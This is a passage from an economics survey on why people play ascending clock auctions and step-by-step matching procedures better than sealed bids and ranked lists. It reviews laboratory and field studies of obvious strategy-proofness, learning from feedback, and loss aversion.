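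In Esponda and Vespa's earlier version, voting blue could lose and voting red could win, so blue was dominant but not obviously dominant. About 10 percent of students voted correctly from the start. The two experiments differed in other ways, but there is little sign that obvious dominance made the vote much easier.

The test is also uninformative when a game contains no uncertainty. Each option then has only one possible outcome, so its best and worst outcomes are the same and any best choice is obviously dominant. The buyer facing two firms of known value had an obviously dominant offer, yet more than half of participants did not consistently make it. Linchen Zhang gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle with a unique solution. Filling it in correctly is obviously dominant because no outcome is better than solving the puzzle, but the player still has to find the solution.

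### An easy choice that fails the test

Linchen Zhang also describes a game with the opposite problem. Two players each pick a whole number from 0 to *K*, and each earns her own number plus λ times the other player's, where λ is larger than *K*. Suppose *K* is 10 and λ is 20. Whatever the other player picks, a player earns 1 more for each 1 she adds to her own number, so both players should pick 10.

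Picking 10 is not obviously dominant, because it earns 10 if the other player picks 0, while picking 0 earns 200 if the other player picks 10. A player who cannot compare the two choices separately for each number the other player might pick sees only that 10 earns between 10 and 210 and 0 earns between 0 and 200. Because these ranges overlap, she cannot be certain that 10 is better. By Nagel and Saitto's measure, the game has the highest possible complexity because none of the eleven numbers is eliminated.

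Zhang proves that when λ is larger than *K*, no strategy-proof sequence of moves with the same outcomes is obviously strategy-proof. When λ is 1, however, an obviously strategy-proof sequence exists. The players take turns raising their numbers by 1, watch each other, and cannot start again once they stop. The best choice and the reason for it are the same in both cases, so it is odd for a measure of difficulty to depend on λ.

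Tests based on the worst and best outcomes cannot detect why the choice is easy. The other player's number adds the same amount to both options, so it doesn't affect the difference between their payoffs. A player can notice this without considering what the other will pick.

Zhang infers from this argument that the game is easy, but evidence from similar games is mixed. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, competing earned a player 5 more whatever the opponent did, yet many players cooperated when they did not know the opponent's move. Some of them may have cooperated out of generosity, since competing hurt the opponent. In the number game, a higher number benefits both players, so a generous player would have even more reason to pick 10.

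Zhang proposes a different criterion, which starts by defining some strategies as neighbours, such as numbers or bids one step apart. One strategy is better than another if it does at least as well in every case and strictly better in some. A game passes if a player who keeps moving to a better neighbour always ends at a dominant strategy. The number game passes because each step up earns 1 more. Sudoku fails if neighbouring solutions differ in one cell, because correcting one of two mistakes still leaves the puzzle unsolved.

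The sealed-bid auction also passes, although people play it badly. Zhang's explanation is that comparing neighbouring bids helps only people who think of doing it, and a bidder who must name a single figure has no particular reason to consider bidding a dollar more or less. The clock auction gives her a reason, because at each price she must decide whether to leave now or stay for one more step.

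## Why ascending clock auctions are played better than sealed bids

Obvious dominance and the comparison of neighbouring bids both imply that people should bid better on a clock than under sealed bids, but for different reasons. The 1987 experiment that first measured the gap could not distinguish between the two explanations, and it had only two groups of bidders in each format. Li repeated it with 18 groups per format.

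### Li's two pairs of auctions

Li put 144 students at Ohio State University into fixed groups of four. Half the groups played ten second-price sealed-bid auctions, and the other half played ten clock auctions. Each student's value was the sum of a number between $10 and $110, shared by her group, and a personal number between $0 and $20. She knew only the total. After each round, everyone saw the bids in order, their own profit and the winner's profit.

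Some students might have known one of these formats from outside the laboratory, so Li then had every group play ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant. In each round, the computer drew a hidden amount X between $0 and $3. In the sealed-bid version, the highest bidder won only if her bid exceeded the second-highest by more than X, and she paid the second-highest bid plus X. In the clock version, the price rose by another X after the last rival left, and the remaining bidder won only if she stayed until it stopped. As before, a bidder's best strategy was to bid her own value or quit when the price reached it, and this strategy was obviously dominant only in the clock version.

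Li measured errors by the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. In the standard auctions, this gap is the difference between the actual price and the price that theory predicts.

| Average error | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| With X, rounds 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| With X, rounds 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

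All four differences are statistically significant. The errors are also large relative to the winner's earnings, which average only about $4 in a standard auction if everyone bids their value. Errors fell detectably with practice only in the standard sealed-bid auctions, where they were still larger in the last five rounds than in the first five rounds of the clock auctions.

The unfamiliar variant makes it less likely that students did better on the clock just because they had seen clock auctions before. But the students who played the variant on a clock had just played ten rounds of the ordinary clock auction, so some of their advantage could come from that practice.

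The formats also differ in ways other than obvious dominance. A clock bidder answers yes-or-no questions, sees how many rivals remain, considers prices in order from a low start, and watches the auction move toward its result. She can also react when rivals leave, for example by quitting as soon as two others have quit. A sealed bid cannot express such a plan, so the two games are not quite equivalent. Li's clock also started at the highest multiple of $25 below the group's common number, which ruled out very low bids.

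### From a sealed bid to a full clock in steps

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021), in *Obviousness around the clock*, separated several of these differences by adding three formats between the two that Li compared:

| Format | How people bid | When they see a clock | Rivals' exits shown | Obviously dominant strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid | one figure | never | no | no |
| Passive clock | one figure | after bidding | no | no |
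| Passive clock with exits | one figure | after bidding | yes | no |
| Blind clock | live | while bidding | no | yes |
| Full clock | live | while bidding | yes | yes |

With a passive clock, a student submits a sealed bid and then watches the price rise. The computer withdraws her at the price she bid, and she cannot intervene. The rules are the same as in a sealed-bid auction, so obvious dominance gives no reason to expect better bids. The blind clock works like the full clock, except that the screen always shows the original number of bidders. Students still choose when to leave as the price rises, but they cannot see others drop out, which makes this the live auction closest to a sealed bid.

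The 340 participants were students in Berlin, with 64 to 72 in each format. They bid for prizes in euros, using Li's values and screens and translated instructions. They played ten standard auctions, then ten with the hidden X. In the two original formats, they behaved almost exactly as Li's students had.

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch measured errors by the average gap between a bid and the bidder's value. They left out winning bids, because nobody knows how long the winner of a clock auction would have stayed. They also counted any sealed bid below the clock's starting price as if it were at that price, so that the clock would not look better merely because it ruled out very low bids. After the first three rounds, the steps from sealed bid to full clock closed these shares of the gap:

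| Step | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Watching a clock resolve a sealed bid | about 50% |
| Bidding on the clock | 12%, not statistically significant |
| Seeing rivals leave | almost 40% |

Only the second step, live bidding, makes truthful bidding obviously dominant, and it had the smallest effect. However, each step's share of the gap depends on the order in which the steps are added. Adding exits to the passive clock closed 25 percent of the gap, which leaves about a quarter for live bidding if it is added last. Live bidding therefore seems to help more when people can see their rivals exit, so 12 percent may understate its contribution to the usual clock auction.

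The passive clock also changed the direction of people's mistakes. Students in every format began by bidding far too little. Under sealed bids they then overcorrected, until about 40 percent of bids were more than €1 above the bidder's value. In the other four formats, that share stayed below 20 percent. By the tenth round, the average error was no longer significantly larger under sealed bids than with the blind version of the passive clock. But sealed bids produced three times as many overbids as underbids, while the passive clock produced about twice as many underbids as overbids.

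Obvious dominance explains the first round better. Average errors in that round were €12 to €15 in the three sealed-bid formats and €6 to €10 in the two with live bidding. The theory is about recognising a good strategy without experience, so it should matter most in the first round. The shares in the table exclude the first three rounds.

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch reply that live auctions may simply have been more familiar. After watching one auction on a passive clock, students did better in their second round than live bidders had done in their first. Live bidding also gave no early advantage in the auctions with a hidden X, which were unfamiliar to everyone. But students had already played ten auctions by then, so this comparison is a poor test of how inexperienced people bid.

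Over the ten standard rounds, students who bid on the blind clock were about one round ahead of those who watched a passive one. We would expect this lead if seeing the clock is what helps, since students with a passive clock first see it after their first bid. When exits were visible, students who bid on the clock were about two rounds ahead.

The effect of seeing rivals leave is harder to explain, because a bidder who knows what the prize is worth to her has nothing to learn from it. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch looked for an explanation after seeing the results. On the full clock, when a student's rivals had left within €2 of her own value in one round, her error in the next was about €1.55 smaller. This did not happen reliably in any other format. The researchers suggest, only as an idea for later work, that a rival's exit near her own value may make a bidder think about what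 she would gain or lose by winning at that price.

### How bidders seem to decide

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch also fitted a statistical model to the bids. In the model, a bidder either compares all possible bids at once by their average profit or starts from a low bid and repeatedly decides whether to go one step higher. Either way, she is more likely to choose what pays better but sometimes makes mistakes, and she may give extra weight to avoiding dominated choices.

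The first description fitted only the plain sealed-bid auction, while the second fitted all four formats with a clock, including those in which people merely watched it. Someone who thinks in steps and sometimes stops by mistake has many chances to stop before she reaches her value, so she will sometimes underbid, which would offset a tendency to overbid. But such mistakes cannot fully explain why people play clock auctions better. Li's simulations of a standard model of random mistakes suggested larger errors on the clock than under sealed bids, whereas students made larger errors under sealed bids.

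After the first three rounds, students gave money about the same weight in every format. They also seemed to recognise, beyond what the average profits implied, that bidding below one's value is a mistake, but they showed no such recognition for bidding above it. The full clock differed only in that students recognised underbidding as a mistake even better, and only in the standard auctions.

The model also estimates whether bidders take account of having reached a certain price. Suppose a bidder considers staying in for one more step at a price €5 above her value. Before the auction, the chance that her last rival will leave at exactly that price might be 1 percent, so planning to stay costs her 5 cents on average. Once the clock has reached that price and she is still in, the chance might be 20 percent, so staying costs her €1 on average. In every format, including the live ones, the estimates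 fit bidders who use the chance from before the auction.

If this is right, live bidding did not get people to reason from their actual situation. The most visible sign is that live bidders who stayed in after the price passed their value dropped out at widely scattered prices, as if they saw no urgent reason to leave. But they were a minority, and the conclusion depends on the model describing their choices well.

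### Changing the cost of a loss

If bidders in a sealed-bid auction weigh average profits and do not see that overbidding is dominated, they should overbid less when losses are larger. Georganas, Levin and McGee (2017), in *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions*, tested this by multiplying every loss in a second-price sealed-bid auction by 0.1, 1 or 20. Someone who bids her value never loses money, so the multiplier doesn't change her best bid.

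In one set of sessions, groups of three students bid for an object worth between 0 and 100 points to each of them. Bids exceeded values by an average of about 2.8 points with a multiplier of 1, 7.5 points with a multiplier of 0.1, and 1.1 points with a multiplier of 20. Students adjusted their bids as soon as the experimenters announced a new multiplier. They had few losses to learn from, because with the two lower multipliers they lost money in only 5.8 percent of auctions, and the median loss was ten cents.

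Georganas and colleagues suggest that overbidders know they might lose money but are too optimistic. They may overestimate how much a higher bid improves their chance of winning, or underestimate how much they will lose if they win at a price above their value.

McGee and Levin (2019), in *How obvious is the dominant strategy in an English Auction*, made the same kind of change to English auctions and found little effect on bids. This suggests that people bidding on a clock follow the dominant strategy whatever the size of the possible losses, as expected if they can see that it is best. The result fits obvious dominance well, but it does not show which feature of the clock makes the strategy easy to see.

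### A dollar more or a dollar less

Zhang offers a reason why a clock might help even people who only watch it. Consider again the bidder who values the object at $3.50, in an auction with whole-dollar bids from $0 to $7 and no sale in a tie. Two bids that are a dollar apart give different results only if the highest rival bid equals the lower of the two:

| Bids compared | Rival bid that matters | Effect of choosing the higher bid |
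|---|---|---|
| $0 and $1 | $0 | gains $3.50 |
| $1 and $2 | $1 | gains $2.50 |
| $2 and $3 | $2 | gains $1.50 |
| $3 and $4 | $3 | gains $0.50 |
| $4 and $5 | $4 | loses $0.50 |
| $5 and $6 | $5 | loses $1.50 |
| $6 and $7 | $6 | loses $2.50 |

In general, if her value is *v* and the highest rival bid is *m*, raising her bid from *b* to *b* + 1 changes her payoff by *v* − *b* when *m* = *b* and otherwise leaves it unchanged. She therefore only has to ask whether *b* is below her value. If she starts at $1, she will move up to $2, $3 and $4 and then stop. If she starts at $7, she will move down to $4. Each step leaves her at least as well off against every rival bid, so $4 must be at least as good as $7, and she never has to compare the two directly.

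With a clock that rises a dollar at a time, she faces these questions in order. At $3, she can leave or stay for one more step. Her choice matters only if her last rival leaves at $3, in which case staying buys the object for $3 and earns her $0.50. At $4, staying could only win her the object at a $0.50 loss, so she leaves. With a passive clock, she makes no choices as the price rises, but her bid is still resolved one price at a time, which Zhang thinks makes the comparisons easier to notice.

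Li's comparison could not separate this explanation from obvious dominance, because the live clock changes both what the explanation relies on and whether the dominant strategy is obvious. The passive clock changes only what the explanation relies on, and it closed half of the gap, which is Zhang's main evidence. The explanation does not account for the benefit of seeing rivals leave, which Zhang attributes to learning. It also does not explain why sealed bidders tend to bid too much, since a bid that is a dollar too low is just as easy to improve as one that is a dollar too high.

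In *Define Obvious*, Gagnon-Bartsch describes an ongoing experiment that could provide further evidence. It makes small changes to the English auction for which competing measures of complexity give different results.

### Noticing a comparison or learning from the result

As Zhang acknowledges, learning from feedback can also explain the effect of the passive clock. Students saw the clock only after they had bid, so they may have learned from watching what happened to their bid, without comparing it with the bids next to it.

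The experimenters, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, are closer to this view. In *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, they conclude that people do not look for a dominant strategy, obvious or not, and have to discover it through feedback. They add that how feedback is presented matters as well as what it contains. In the first round, students who had read that a clock would follow did no better than other sealed bidders, so a description of the clock was not enough. This result fits both explanations, though, since people might need to see the clock run before they notice the comparisons.

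To separate the effect of comparing neighbouring bids from the effect of feedback, an experimenter could prompt people to make the comparisons without giving them feedback. For example, bidders in a single auction could say, for each price from $0 upwards, whether they would leave or stay for another dollar, and learn the result only at the end. If the comparisons matter, these people should bid better than people who name a single figure. A third group could name a figure in each of several auctions and see the full results after each one, but without a clock or any prompt to compare bids. If a passive clock helped more than these results did, feedback about the outcome could not fully explain the clock's benefit.

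An older experiment, reported in Harstad's (2000) *Dominant Strategy Adoption and Bidders' Experience with Pricing Rules*, came close to the first part of this test. It studied how experience with one auction format helps people in another. In one treatment, bidders went through an ordered list of prices and marked each as acceptable or not, and their highest acceptable price became their sealed bid. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch report that this produced underbidding and widely varying bids. Practice with the list also helped less in later sealed-bid auctions than practice with a clock. Yes-or-no questions about prices are therefore not enough by themselves for people to bid well. The result does not refute Zhang's explanation, though, because asking whether a price is acceptable is not quite the same as asking whether to go one step further.

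Harstad also found that people who had taken part in English auctions later bid closer to their values in sealed-bid ones, while people with experience only of sealed bids still overbid substantially. Harstad attributes part of this improvement to considering prices one by one, but most of it to a crude awareness that overbidding leads to losses. Harstad thinks it would be too optimistic to say that the English auction had taught people to recognise the dominant strategy. This favours learning from feedback as the main explanation, although considering prices in turn may also help.

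### Clocks for several units

The auctions discussed so far sell a single object. When bidders want several identical units, a clock can still present prices in order, but truthful bidding is no longer obviously dominant, so obvious dominance cannot explain any advantage the clock has.

In Vickrey's sealed-bid auction for several units, bidders submit a separate bid for each unit they want. The highest bids win, and the price of each unit is a losing bid from another bidder. Ausubel's clock auction reaches the same prices step by step. As the price rises, bidders reduce the number of units they ask for. When a bidder's rivals together want fewer units than are for sale, she "clinches" the remaining units and buys them at the current price, whatever happens later.

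Suppose two units are for sale. Ann values a first unit at $6 and a second at $4, while Bob's values are $5 and $3. Nobody else would pay more than $2. When the price reaches $3, Bob stops asking for a second unit. Ann's rivals now want only one of the two units, so she clinches the other for $3. At $4, Ann stops asking for a second unit, and Bob clinches the remaining one for $4. Truthful sealed bids would give the same result: each would win one unit, with Ann paying Bob's losing bid of $3 and Bob paying Ann's losing bid of $4.

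Kagel and Levin (2009), in *Implementing efficient multi-object auction institutions*, compared the sealed-bid version with two versions of this clock. In one, bidders saw every exit and every clinched unit as it happened, while in the other they learned this only at the end. Groups of four students, who each wanted up to two units, competed for two or three units.

The versions without announcements have a theoretical advantage because truthful bidding is dominant in both. When bidders can see one another's exits, rivals may respond to what a bidder does, so she may do better by not bidding her true values. Truthful bidding is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer the best response to every strategy the others might use.

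The students nevertheless bid significantly closer to their values on the clock with announcements than in either of the other formats, and the allocations were more efficient. Kagel and Levin think the announcements helped because a bidder who stays in above her value to win a unit can clearly see that she risks a loss, and she always loses money on the unit if she wins it. A dynamic format alone was not enough. Years before the Berlin experiment measured the effect in single-object auctions, Kagel and Levin had reached a similar view of those auctions after a small treatment in which 13 participants bid on a clock without seeing exits.

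Zhang proposes another clock auction for selling several units. Bidders would be asked about one unit at a time, which would make each comparison between neighbouring bids more explicit than in Ausubel's auction. Neither auction is obviously strategy-proof for a bidder who wants two or more units, so if people played one better than the other, obvious dominance could not be the reason.

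## Ranking lists and step-by-step choice in matching and allocation

Institutions often allocate school places, hospital jobs and dormitory rooms without an auction. The usual procedure is list submission, in which each participant submits a single, complete ranking of the options and a computer uses the rankings to make the assignments. As with a sealed bid, participants must decide in advance what they would choose in cases they have not seen. A designer can instead let them choose step by step, much as a clock auction lets bidders decide one price at a time.

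### Three rules and one example

Suppose Dan, Eva and Finn each need a school place, and three schools, Hill, Lake and Park, have one place each. The schools rank the applicants, perhaps by exam results or distance from home. Economists call these rankings priorities.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan prefers | Lake | Hill | Park |
| Eva prefers | Hill | Lake | Park |
| Finn prefers | Hill | Lake | Park |
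| Hill's priorities | Dan | Finn | Eva |
| Lake's priorities | Eva | Dan | Finn |
| Park's priorities | Eva | Dan | Finn |

Under serial dictatorship, people choose in a fixed order, regardless of the schools' priorities. If the order is Finn, Dan, Eva, then Finn takes Hill, Dan takes Lake and Eva gets Park.

Top trading cycles, which an earlier section described for people who own goods, also works with priorities. Each school points to the remaining applicant with the highest priority there, and each applicant points to her favourite remaining school. Dan points to Lake, Lake to Eva, Eva to Hill and Hill to Dan. This forms a cycle, so Dan gets Lake, Eva gets Hill and both leave. Finn gets Park.

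In deferred acceptance, a school keeps an applicant only until someone with higher priority applies. For example, Dan applies to Lake, while Eva and Finn apply to Hill. Hill keeps Finn and rejects Eva. Eva then applies to Lake, which drops Dan for her. Dan applies to Hill, which drops Finn for him. Finn applies to Lake, which rejects him, and he ends up at Park.

| Rule | Dan | Eva | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|
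| Serial dictatorship | Lake | Park | Hill |
| Top trading cycles | Lake | Hill | Park |
| Deferred acceptance | Hill | Lake | Park |

After deferred acceptance, Dan and Eva would both gain by swapping places. Top trading cycles makes that swap, but it puts Eva at Hill, where Finn has higher priority. Deferred acceptance always produces a stable outcome, meaning that no applicant would rather attend a school that admitted someone with lower priority.

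A truthful list is a dominant strategy for applicants under all three rules. In serial dictatorship, an applicant's list cannot affect what the people ahead of her take. When her turn comes, she gets the remaining place she ranked highest, so a truthful list gets her the one she most prefers of those left.

In top trading cycles, the school an applicant points to cannot affect which other people trade and leave before her, because any cycle that depends on her choice includes her. If a chain of pointing leads from a school to her, nobody in the chain can leave before she does, so she does not lose that place by waiting. She can therefore safely point to her favourite first.

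The argument for ranking schools honestly is harder under deferred acceptance. A school does not consider how high an applicant has listed it, and it can drop someone it has provisionally kept, so an applicant does not lose a safer place by trying a favourite first. But an application can set off a chain of rejections that ends with the applicant's own rejection, as Finn's did. Dubins and Freedman proved in 1981 that an applicant still cannot gain from a false list.

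Some false lists don't hurt the person who submits them. If Finn had put Park first, he would still have ended up there, and Dan and Eva would have got their favourite schools. The false list would have hurt Finn only in other cases. For example, if Dan had preferred Park to Hill, a truthful list would have got Finn into Hill. Finn has to think about cases like that one to see why he should list Hill first.

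### Untruthful lists in real matches

The National Resident Matching Program assigns graduates of American medical schools to their first jobs. It uses deferred acceptance with adjustments for couples, so an applicant has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to gain from a false list. The program prominently advises applicants to rank jobs in order of preference. Even so, Li reports in the 2024 survey that 17 percent of the applicants questioned by Rees-Jones (2018) said they had submitted an untruthful list. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) had medical students who had recently taken part in the match use the same algorithm in an experiment with real incentives, and 23 percent submitted untruthful lists.

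Scholarships provide a clearer test because researchers can be fairly sure that applicants prefer a degree course with a scholarship to the same course without one. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2021) studied applications for graduate psychology courses in Israel, and Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023) studied undergraduate admissions in Hungary. In both countries, some applicants ranked a course without a scholarship above the same course with one, even though the scholarship was worth thousands of euros.

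These are clear mistakes for anyone who cares only about the place and the money. But the lists do not show that contingent reasoning failed, because nobody gave the applicants a version of the problem that drew their attention to the relevant cases.

An alternative explanation for false lists is that applicants misjudge their chances. In *Misunderstanding the Match*, Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2020) surveyed third-year students at an American medical school. Of the 140 who replied, 63 percent said that their view of their own competitiveness would influence their list at least moderately. Pessimism alone does not justify a false list, because a truthful one is best whatever the applicant's chances. However, an applicant who is certain that a hospital will reject her may think she loses nothing by moving it down her list. She may also think, wrongly, that an ambitious first choice wastes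 the top place on her list.

Some apparent misreports may be genuine preferences. Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues agree in *Response to "Misunderstanding the Match"* (2021) that people tend to like those who like them, and that an applicant is not necessarily irrational to move a hospital up the list after it has shown strong interest. This could explain some of the survey answers, but it probably doesn't explain the scholarship applicants' rankings.

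Applicants may also distrust the advice, and in the past they had some reason to. Before economists redesigned the American match in the 1990s, the hospitals made the offers, and the program wrongly told students that truthful lists were best for them. In the example above, suppose Finn drops out and the schools make the offers. With truthful lists, Hill admits Dan and Lake admits Eva, so each gets a second choice. If Dan leaves Hill off his list, Hill offers the place to Eva, who takes it over Lake, and Lake then admits Dan, who gets his first choice.

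Other applicants receive bad advice. Guillen, Kesten and colleagues (2022) say in *A field evaluation of a matching mechanism* that the advice universities and others give applicants in New South Wales, Australia, is often confusing and misleading. An applicant who follows it may never have tried to work out what a truthful list would do.

Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2022) suggest that some people choose such lists deliberately because of expectations-based loss aversion. They compare what they get with what they expected, and a shortfall hurts more than an equal surplus pleases. Suppose an applicant is sure of a place on a course and has a chance *p* of a scholarship worth *S* if she lists that version first. In a standard form of the theory, putting the scholarship first adds

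*pS* − Λ*p*(1 − *p*)*S*

to the value of her list, where Λ measures how much more weight she gives to losses than to gains. With a scholarship of €5,000, a 10 percent chance and Λ = 1.5, the expected gain is €500 and the expected disappointment counts for €675. She would rather not hope for it. If her chance were above one-third, she would put the scholarship first.

This explains why people pass up options they are unlikely to get, without assuming that they misunderstand the rule. It does not explain why anyone would lower the rank of an option they are likely to get. A simpler explanation is that people ignore small chances, and it also predicts the most errors where success is unlikely.

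### Taking turns instead of submitting lists

In the laboratory, researchers know which outcomes people prefer because the prizes are money. After the auctions described earlier, Li put the same 144 students into new groups of four for ten rounds of serial dictatorship. Each round had four prizes, visible to everyone, drawn from six amounts between $0 and $1.25. Each student also knew her own priority score, a random number from 1 to 10. Half the groups submitted ranked lists of the prizes, while in the other half students took turns choosing from the prizes that were left.

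When students submitted ranking lists, 64 percent of games ended as they would have if everyone had played the dominant strategy, compared with 93 percent when students took turns choosing. In the list groups, the share rose from 57 percent in the first five rounds to 71 percent in the last five. That increase could be due to chance, and the share remained far below that of the groups that took turns.

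Li later ran a single round with 404 new students and prizes of up to $15. The results were similar: 60 percent of games ended correctly when students submitted lists, and 92 percent did when they took turns. A third of the lists were wrong, and students who submitted them lost $2.30 on average.

The most common mistake was to rank the second-best prize first and the best one second. A student who does this loses money only if both prizes are still available when her turn comes. Zhang points out that swapping two adjacent prizes on a list changes the result only when the student would get one of them with the original list and the other with the swapped list. To compare those two results, she needs to know only which prize is bigger. Taking turns forces her to make this comparison, since she sees both prizes and has to take one.

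Taking turns is obviously strategy-proof, but it also removes all uncertainty. A student sees several sums of money and takes the largest, without having to consider hypothetical cases. Brown, Stephenson and Velez, whose experiment is described below, therefore do not consider such procedures an ideal test of theories of simplicity. The difference between the groups is also consistent with loss aversion, because someone who chooses from what is left has no expectations that could be disappointed. Dreyfuss and his co-authors reanalysed these data and found that a model with loss aversion fits the submitted lists better than one without it.

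Lists with mistakes often did no harm. In the ten-round experiment, 29 percent of lists contained a mistake. If mistakes had been independent, all four lists would have been correct in only about a quarter of games, yet 64 percent of games ended with the correct outcome.

### Picking a place and waiting to see

Serial dictatorship can be run by letting people take turns choosing. For deferred acceptance with general priorities, no obviously strategy-proof procedure exists, but students can still apply to one college at a time. In a 2020 experiment, Inácio Bó and Rustamdjan Hakimov tested this procedure, which they call iterative deferred acceptance. In one version, students learned only whether a college had rejected them. In another, they also saw the colleges' current admission cutoffs after each step.

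Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura (2026) report in *Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler* that students in both step-by-step versions applied to their favourite available college more often than students who submitted lists ranked colleges truthfully. Outcomes were also stable more often. Most of the gain came from applying step by step, and the cutoffs added less. Bó and Hakimov attribute the gain to feedback, because a student who tries to outsmart the mechanism and fails finds out at once and can change course.

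Applying truthfully is not even a dominant strategy in the iterative version, so obvious dominance cannot explain the improvement. Other students may base later applications on what has happened so far, which a student's own choices can affect. She can be sure that truthful choices are best only if the others also choose truthfully. Applying step by step still does not guarantee good results. Echenique, Wilson and Yariv (2016) found that participants in a dynamic version of deferred acceptance often skipped potential partners, and only about half the outcomes were stable.

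*Pick-an-Object Mechanisms* (Bó and Hakimov, 2020; journal version 2024) extends the idea to other rules. Each participant tentatively picks an object from a menu. If someone else gets that object, she picks again from a smaller menu, and she keeps her last pick. Bó and Hakimov suspected that people do well in obviously strategy-proof procedures mainly because picking from a menu is easier than writing a ranking. If so, tentative picks should help as well.

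An experiment with 296 students in Berlin compared ranking lists, tentative picks and obviously strategy-proof procedures. Groups of eight students competed for eight objects, and each student earned €22 for her favourite and €3 less for each step down her ranking. In serial dictatorship with tentative picks, everyone picks at once. The person with the highest priority keeps her object, anyone else who picked it picks again, and the procedure moves on to the next person.

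Top trading cycles has an obviously strategy-proof version only when priorities ensure that at most two people at a time have top priority for any of the remaining objects. Each of them tentatively owns the objects for which she has top priority, and says whether one of these is her favourite. If she says yes, she takes it and leaves. If both say no, each must want something the other owns, so they trade. An owner loses nothing by truthfully saying no, because she still has her own objects if the other person leaves.

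The share of students who were truthful under each rule was:

| Rule | Lists | Tentative picks | Obviously strategy-proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top trading cycles, general priorities | 35% | 55% | does not exist |
| Top trading cycles, restricted priorities | 56% | 67% | 77% |
| Serial dictatorship | 72% | 75% | 98% |

The three-point difference between lists and picks in serial dictatorship could be due to chance. The other differences are statistically significant, but truthfulness was harder to achieve with lists, because a student had to rank all eight objects correctly, while someone making picks had to be right only in the picks she had to make. When Bó and Hakimov counted a list as truthful if it was correct down to the object the student received, the advantage of tentative picks remained with general priorities but was no longer significant with restricted ones.

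The design also favoured the obviously strategy-proof procedures, since students using them had already played 14 rounds of one before they reached serial dictatorship. Some parts of these procedures were still difficult. In top trading cycles, students were truthful 93 percent of the time when they only had to take their favourite object, but 56 percent when they had to turn down objects they owned and wait for a better one.

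### Why more truthful people did not get better objects

In the Berlin experiment, students received better objects when they made tentative picks than when they submitted ranking lists. This was true even in serial dictatorship, where hardly any more of them were truthful with tentative picks. Many more students were truthful under the obviously strategy-proof procedures, but they received no better objects than with tentative picks.

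Bó and Hakimov attribute this to mistakes being more likely to leave a student worse off in the obviously strategy-proof procedures. Suppose a student with low priority tentatively picks her second-favourite object. If people ahead of her take both of her top two, she picks again from what is left, and her mistake has changed nothing, though the experimenters still count her as untruthful. When students take turns, each makes one final choice, so a student who takes her second-favourite object while her favourite is available always ends up worse off.

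The share of people who are truthful is therefore a poor measure of how well a procedure works when some mistakes have no consequences. It is a better measure of whether people recognise a dominant strategy, though still an imperfect one, because a student who expects her early picks not to matter may not take much care over them.

### Trading shifts one step at a time

Chernulich and colleagues tested whether choosing step by step helps in itself. In their setting, five people each own one of five objects ordered along a line, such as work shifts at 6 a.m., 9 a.m., noon, 3 p.m. and 6 p.m. Each person has a favourite and, on either side of it, likes objects less the further away they are.

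With such preferences, people can trade shifts using the Crawler, a rule Bade introduced in 2019. Anyone who likes her own shift best among those remaining keeps it and leaves. Neighbours who each prefer the other's shift swap. These steps repeat until everyone has left. In the gradual version, each person first decides whether to keep her shift or try to move earlier or later. After that, she only chooses whether to stop or continue in the same direction.

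Suppose a woman owns the 6 a.m. shift and likes noon best, then 9 a.m., then her own. If she tries to move to a later shift, at worst she keeps 6 a.m., which is what she gets by stopping, so trying to move is obviously dominant. In a gradual version of top trading cycles, she instead names the shift she wants. As in the earlier example of Ann, Bob and Carol, naming noon is dominant but not obviously dominant, because it might leave her with 6 a.m., while naming 9 a.m. might get her that shift.

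Two hundred students in Osaka played 20 rounds of one version each. Chernulich and colleagues chose the preferences so that all four versions would give the same result if everyone was truthful. They scored each result by how highly people ranked what they received, and expressed it as a share of the score under truthful play:

| Version | Score achieved | Truthful first choice | Truthful throughout |
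|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler, gradual | 93% | 94% | 63% |
| Crawler, lists | 81% | 55% | 49% |
| Top trading cycles, gradual | 80% | 52% | 52% |
| Top trading cycles, lists | 86% | 69% | 66% |

People played the Crawler better when they chose gradually, but they played top trading cycles worse. Feedback cannot explain the difference, because people in both gradual versions learned when someone else had taken the object they had chosen. On Nagel and Saitto's measure of complexity, both gradual versions score 5 and both list versions score 15, so the measure wrongly predicts that top trading cycles would be easier with gradual choice than with lists.

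The results fit obvious dominance better, since only the gradual Crawler has this property. But its high rate of truthful first choices partly reflects how truthfulness was defined, because a student in the gradual Crawler only had to choose the right direction, while in the other versions she had to identify her favourite among all five objects. Students in the gradual Crawler were also not clearly more likely to be truthful throughout. With only two sessions per version, its advantage in the overall score over top trading cycles with lists is not statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities within sessions.

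Choosing step by step helped with top trading cycles in Berlin but not in Osaka, possibly because the Osaka lists were easy. The Osaka software accepted only rankings that declined in each direction from a single favourite, which allows just 16 rankings of five objects on a line. Participants in Berlin could rank eight objects in any of 40,320 orders, so a procedure that spared them the ranking could help much more.

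### Sharing out hours of work

Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024), in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, found a case in which an obviously strategy-proof procedure did not improve outcomes. Two people divide 20 units of a good, and each has an ideal amount. For example, an instructor might have 20 hours of tutoring to divide between two assistants, one of whom wants 5 hours and the other 17.

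The uniform rule starts by giving each assistant 10 hours. If both want more than 10, or both want less, each keeps 10. Otherwise, one assistant's hours rise and the other's fall by the same amount until one of them reaches her ideal. In this example, one assistant gets 5 hours and the other gets 15.

If the assistants report their ideals, telling the truth is a dominant strategy. If her partner reports 5, an assistant can get anything from 10 to 15 hours, and the rule gives her the amount in this range closest to her own report. Her report cannot change the range, so she does best by reporting her true ideal.

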